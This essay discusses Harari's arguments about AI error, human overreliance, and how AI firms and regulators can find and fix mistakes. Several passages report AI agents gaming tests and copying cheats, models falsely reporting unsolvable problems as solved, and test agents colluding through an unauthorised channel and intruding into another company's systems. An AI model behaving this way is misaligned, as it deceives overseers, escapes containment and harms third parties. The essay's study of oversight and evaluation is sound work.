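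Johnson may keep his own judgement when he uses AI, as he says he does, but Shaw and Nave's participants were confident too. The most serious case is Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Harari told Gardels that some people he had spoken to said soldiers bombed the targets it produced after very little review, while others said analysts checked each target thoroughly. He didn't know which to believe, and thought practice had probably varied during the war.

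None of this shows that people think AI is infallible. Shaw and Nave found that participants rejected more of the wrong answers when they earned money for being right and got immediate feedback. Someone who believed a book was infallible wouldn't start doubting it for a small bonus. Most overreliance looks more like saving effort than like faith. That should make it easier to remedy, but a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient in either case.

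### Learning, self-doubt and self-correction

Robinson argues that AI does not already correct itself, despite what the term "machine learning" suggests, because an AI "doesn't know what it doesn't know". The way training works supports his argument. A training program compares a model's output with a target and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. This can remove errors measured against the target, but it cannot show that the target is wrong. Amazon's program and Facebook's algorithms both learned well, but people outside the training process had to notice that they had learned the wrong thing.

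Johnson replies that software companies release updates constantly and respond to complaints. When users disliked the colder tone of GPT-5, OpenAI made the next version warmer. This process does correct faults, but only those that users notice and dislike. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter people too much, and said that training on users' approval had contributed to the problem.

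Harari wants engineers to teach AI systems that they are fallible. The spread from 4% to 59% in Artificial Analysis's results suggests that developers have considerable control over how readily a model guesses. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. Changing the scoring would be easy, but a model also has to report its doubts. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved, which by Harari's definition is finding an error without admitting it.

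Doubt about facts also doesn't correct a bad goal. A recommendation algorithm that accurately estimated its own uncertainty about what would keep people in Myanmar watching would still have shown them hatred. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which describes a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose its plan is equally likely to benefit a person by 10 points or harm her by 6. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks first, and she allows the plan only if it is good for her, the expected value is 5. So a machine trying to serve her has a reason to let her stop it.

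The result depends on her judging the plan well. If she approves whatever the machine proposes, as the experiments on overreliance suggest many people would, asking her is no better than going ahead without asking. Self-doubt in machines is useful, but it doesn't replace people who are willing and able to reject a machine's plan.

### When AI agents check each other

Perhaps other AI systems could do the checking. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test how they affect one another. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

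Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer didn't stop cheating from spreading. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. Similarly, a bishop stopped Kramer's witch trial in Innsbruck, but Kramer's ideas spread anyway.

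Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the models, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

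Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary work. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found a related weakness on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did.

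Harari wants several newspapers and courts because each may catch what the others miss. Many copies of one model don't provide that check, since they share the same training and probably the same blind spots. The two studies suggest that agents can correct each other when one of them is assigned to object and does so early, or when the model tends not to copy other agents.

### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

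Mathematics offers the best case against pessimism about AI error. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, and however confident the author sounded. Anyone can download the file and check it again, even with an independently written checker.

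Kelly and colleagues mention two achievements of 2026: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. A model may have made any number of failed attempts before reaching such a result. The kernel that checks the proofs rejects all of these, so a model that is prone to error can still produce a reliable proof.

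People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. If someone writes a definition slightly wrong, Lean will correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement, which is the problem of the badly chosen goal again. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually much easier than reading a proof that may be thousands of lines long. Programmers can use the same method to show that software meets a precise specification. Nobody has such a specification for a fair prison sentence or a healthy news feed, so people will have to look for errors there themselves.

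## How errors by AI companies could be found and fixed

### Safeguards and the shutdown switch

Harari doubts that engineers can make an AI system safe by building protections into it before release. He told Gardels that AI learns and changes by itself, and that if its makers could anticipate everything it would do, it wouldn't be AI. They therefore can't write a rule for every mistake it might make.

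This is too pessimistic, because some safeguards work even when nobody predicted the mistake. If a bank lets a program transfer no more than $1,000 a day, the limit reduces the damage whether the program has misread an invoice or fallen for a fraud. But a limit is useful only if the system can't get round it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began working together to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

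The usual fallback is to switch the system off. Harari told Gardels that he trusts this "only on a very small scale", such as stopping a single program that tried to launch nuclear missiles. But he expects billions of "AI bureaucrats" to work in hospitals, schools and armies, and nobody could close all the world's hospitals if their software proved faulty. He compares the promise to switch AI off to one that coal and oil companies might have made a century ago, to stop the Industrial Revolution if it caused too much pollution.

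A software failure in July 2024 showed the problem on a small scale. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A hospital that wants to be able to switch a system off needs another way of working, such as paper records or a second supplier, and has to pay for it even when nothing is wrong.

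### What Harari proposes

In a video for Big Think, Harari calls for "living institutions" whose talented, well-equipped staff can spot dangers as they arise. He prefers them to rigid rules written in advance and doesn't think a society can rely on the letter of the law or on one charismatic genius.

Harari earlier wanted something closer to a licensing office. In an April 2023 essay for The Economist, he called for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration to stop companies from releasing powerful AI tools before making them safe. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* objects that drugs behave more predictably than AI, and that the watchdog institutions Harari later proposed are vaguer than the regulator they replaced. The second objection is fair for the video, in which Harari doesn't say what the institutions' staff could order a company to do.

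Harari proposes four principles for democracies in *Nexus*, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's website. Anyone who collects data about a person should use it mainly for that person's benefit. No single body should hold all the data. If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens should be able to inspect them in return. Finally, people need room to change and to rest, so an old score shouldn't follow someone for life. Harari would also ban bots from posing as humans.

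In May 2024 Harari joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to protect whistleblowers, give auditors access to companies, and adopt policies that take effect automatically when models reach certain levels of ability. They also said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it. Harari does not mention these powers in the video.

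Speaking in Japan in March 2025, Harari said that social media companies should answer for what their algorithms promote, though not for everything users post. In the record of the talk, Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, he also describes asking AI developers why they are in such a hurry. They tell him they can't trust their competitors to slow down, but when he asks whether they will be able to trust the superintelligent AI they are building, they say yes. He makes the same point in an afterword to the 2025 paperback of *Nexus* and concludes that people need to rebuild trust in one another first.

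That could take a long time, and it may not be necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. The treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Rival AI companies could likewise accept limits that outsiders can check.

Harari signed two public calls in the autumn of 2025. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. In October, he backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would end only if scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

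Harari doesn't want to stop AI altogether, although in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At an October 2026 event reported in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said companies should use existing AI for medicine and transport and not race to superintelligence.

Governments could abuse these powers. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Harari's 2023 proposals, predicts that a state in control of AI would turn it against disobedient citizens. By Harari's reasoning, a regulator is as fallible as a company and needs courts and journalists to correct it. The article favors leaving AI free of government control and spreading it among many owners. This would prevent a monopoly, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for looking for errors.

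### A constitution that admits mistakes

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants it to put safety first, because the company's current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic also expects parts of the document to look wrong in retrospect and intends to revise them.

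Anthropic's constitution for Claude is much closer to the US Constitution than to the Ten Commandments, since its human authors admit that they may be wrong and expect to amend it. However, Anthropic can amend it alone, whereas Congress needs three quarters of the states to agree. Training a model on a text also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so somebody, preferably from outside Anthropic, has to check how Claude behaves.

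### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, is one outside checker. It reviews the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own systems. One of these dangers is that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose the time they need to notice problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

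By August Anthropic was discussing such acceleration, but its public account was more reassuring than the one it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

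The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

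METR had also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

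Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urges Congress to subpoena the full report. Letting officials read it confidentially would be a good compromise, because it would provide a second opinion without giving the data to rivals.

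### Who pays the evaluators

METR has become more independent of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it didn't remove anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which six METR evaluators have access similar to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without the company's consent. Anthropic may still redact confidential details, but METR may tell readers about the redactions. METR took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

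The company's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts.

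Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. A company currently chooses its evaluators and negotiates their access, and neither METR nor Accenture can order it to fix anything.

Still, Anthropic has disclosed some embarrassing mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes one related to chemical and biological risks, an eleven-month gap in an automated filter's coverage that the company didn't notice at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for disclosures the company didn't have to make, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. By Harari's standard, Anthropic would deserve credit for admitting the gap and criticism for taking so long to find it.

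### What governments can require

Laws can make disclosure compulsory. The main ones for frontier developers are these:

| Law | Date | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
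| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the state reporting rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the audits that Illinois was the first state to require. In California, a developer has to follow the safety framework it writes and publishes, so a cautious company may face more legal trouble than a careless one. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

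The European Commission has the strongest powers, which The Next Web (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Companies would find the loss of the European market harder to ignore than a public report. In early December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers wouldn't cover one of the places where serious errors first appear.

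### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, covers a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

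Anthropic can't repair most of these programs itself. The maintainers, some of them unpaid volunteers, have to confirm each report, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Some may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But AI has made flaws far easier to find than to fix, and a long list of known flaws is useful to attackers if it leaks.

Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, the developers of a program called Apache Struts released a patch for a security flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and from May hackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. Companies and regulators should therefore record how many errors they have fixed and how long each fix took, as well as how many errors they have found.

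### Which errors users notice

Johnson thinks Harari overlooks how software companies already correct themselves through frequent updates and user feedback. He compares this cycle to Article V of the US Constitution and argues that AI companies work the same way.

He is right about many ordinary faults. If a chatbot crashes or takes too long to answer, users complain at once and the company has good reason to listen. Feedback works less well when users can't recognise the error. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar disease and gets a confident wrong answer may go away satisfied, and the company will count the exchange as a success.

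Users may also reward an error. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that used these ratings to guide changes to its chatbot would make it more flattering.

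Johnson's own example shows how hard this is to notice. Before commenting on an important document at work, he asked Google's Gemini whether it agreed with his intuitions, and it mostly did. He regards this check as a form of self-correction. Its response led him to soften some remarks, which was probably useful, but Gemini tends to agree with its users, so its agreement is weak evidence that he was right.

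In other cases the person harmed isn't the customer. A bank may be happy with the program it bought to decide on loans, while a rejected applicant has no account with the software company and no way to file a complaint. Likewise, Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar responded to the people who clicked on hateful posts, not the people those posts endangered. Courts, journalists and regulators are useful here because they can hear from people whose satisfaction doesn't affect sales.

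### Whether correction can keep up

METR's November review of the August report covered models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, the company made progress in the weeks before the public got the review that would previously have taken more than seven months. At that pace, a yearly audit of the kind Illinois will require would cover what used to be about two years of progress.

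Testing is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. Evaluators then have to invent harder tasks or rely more on judgement, and both take time. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

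Some kinds of correction can speed up too. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model during training, before its release. Törnberg suggests ways for AI agents to share the work of scientific research. Operators could earn the right to publish by reviewing other work. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Publication would be provisional, and when someone refuted a result, the record would link the correction to later work that relied on that result.

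Törnberg doesn't assume these rules will work for AI agents, and proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. Faster checking by AI wouldn't by itself speed up the people who must act on the findings, and the slowest step may be a court case or a vote in parliament.

### Errors too large to learn from

Most self-correction depends on people still being able to respond after an error. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. Regulators let the model keep flying, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. They then grounded it worldwide until Boeing had changed the software involved. By then 346 people had died, but the regulators and engineers were still there to correct the error.

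Harari fears that AI could cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to find and fix the errors behind it. He argues in *Nexus* that industrial societies learned to use their new powers only after imperial conquest, world wars and totalitarian rule. In a comment accompanying the 2025 call for red lines, he warned that with AI humanity may not get the chance to learn from its mistakes. An institution that reacts to dangers as they arise offers little protection if humanity cannot recover from the first serious one. He therefore wants a ban on superintelligence as well as better institutions.

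Harari told The Nerve's audience that a less intelligent being has never controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. The comparison is weak, because chickens didn't design humans or decide what humans would learn. His own example of Iranian physicists taking orders from theologians also suggests that greater expertise doesn't always bring control, although the difference in ability there is small compared with the one he fears. Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system, but the case for caution is that they might be unable to regain it.

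A ban could also be a mistake, which is presumably why the 2025 statement includes conditions for lifting it. Scientists might find it hard to agree that superintelligence is safe without building something close to it, so the ban could last longer than its supporters intend. That might delay cures for serious diseases, and some patients would die waiting. But a later government could repeal the ban, whereas it might be unable to take power back from a machine.
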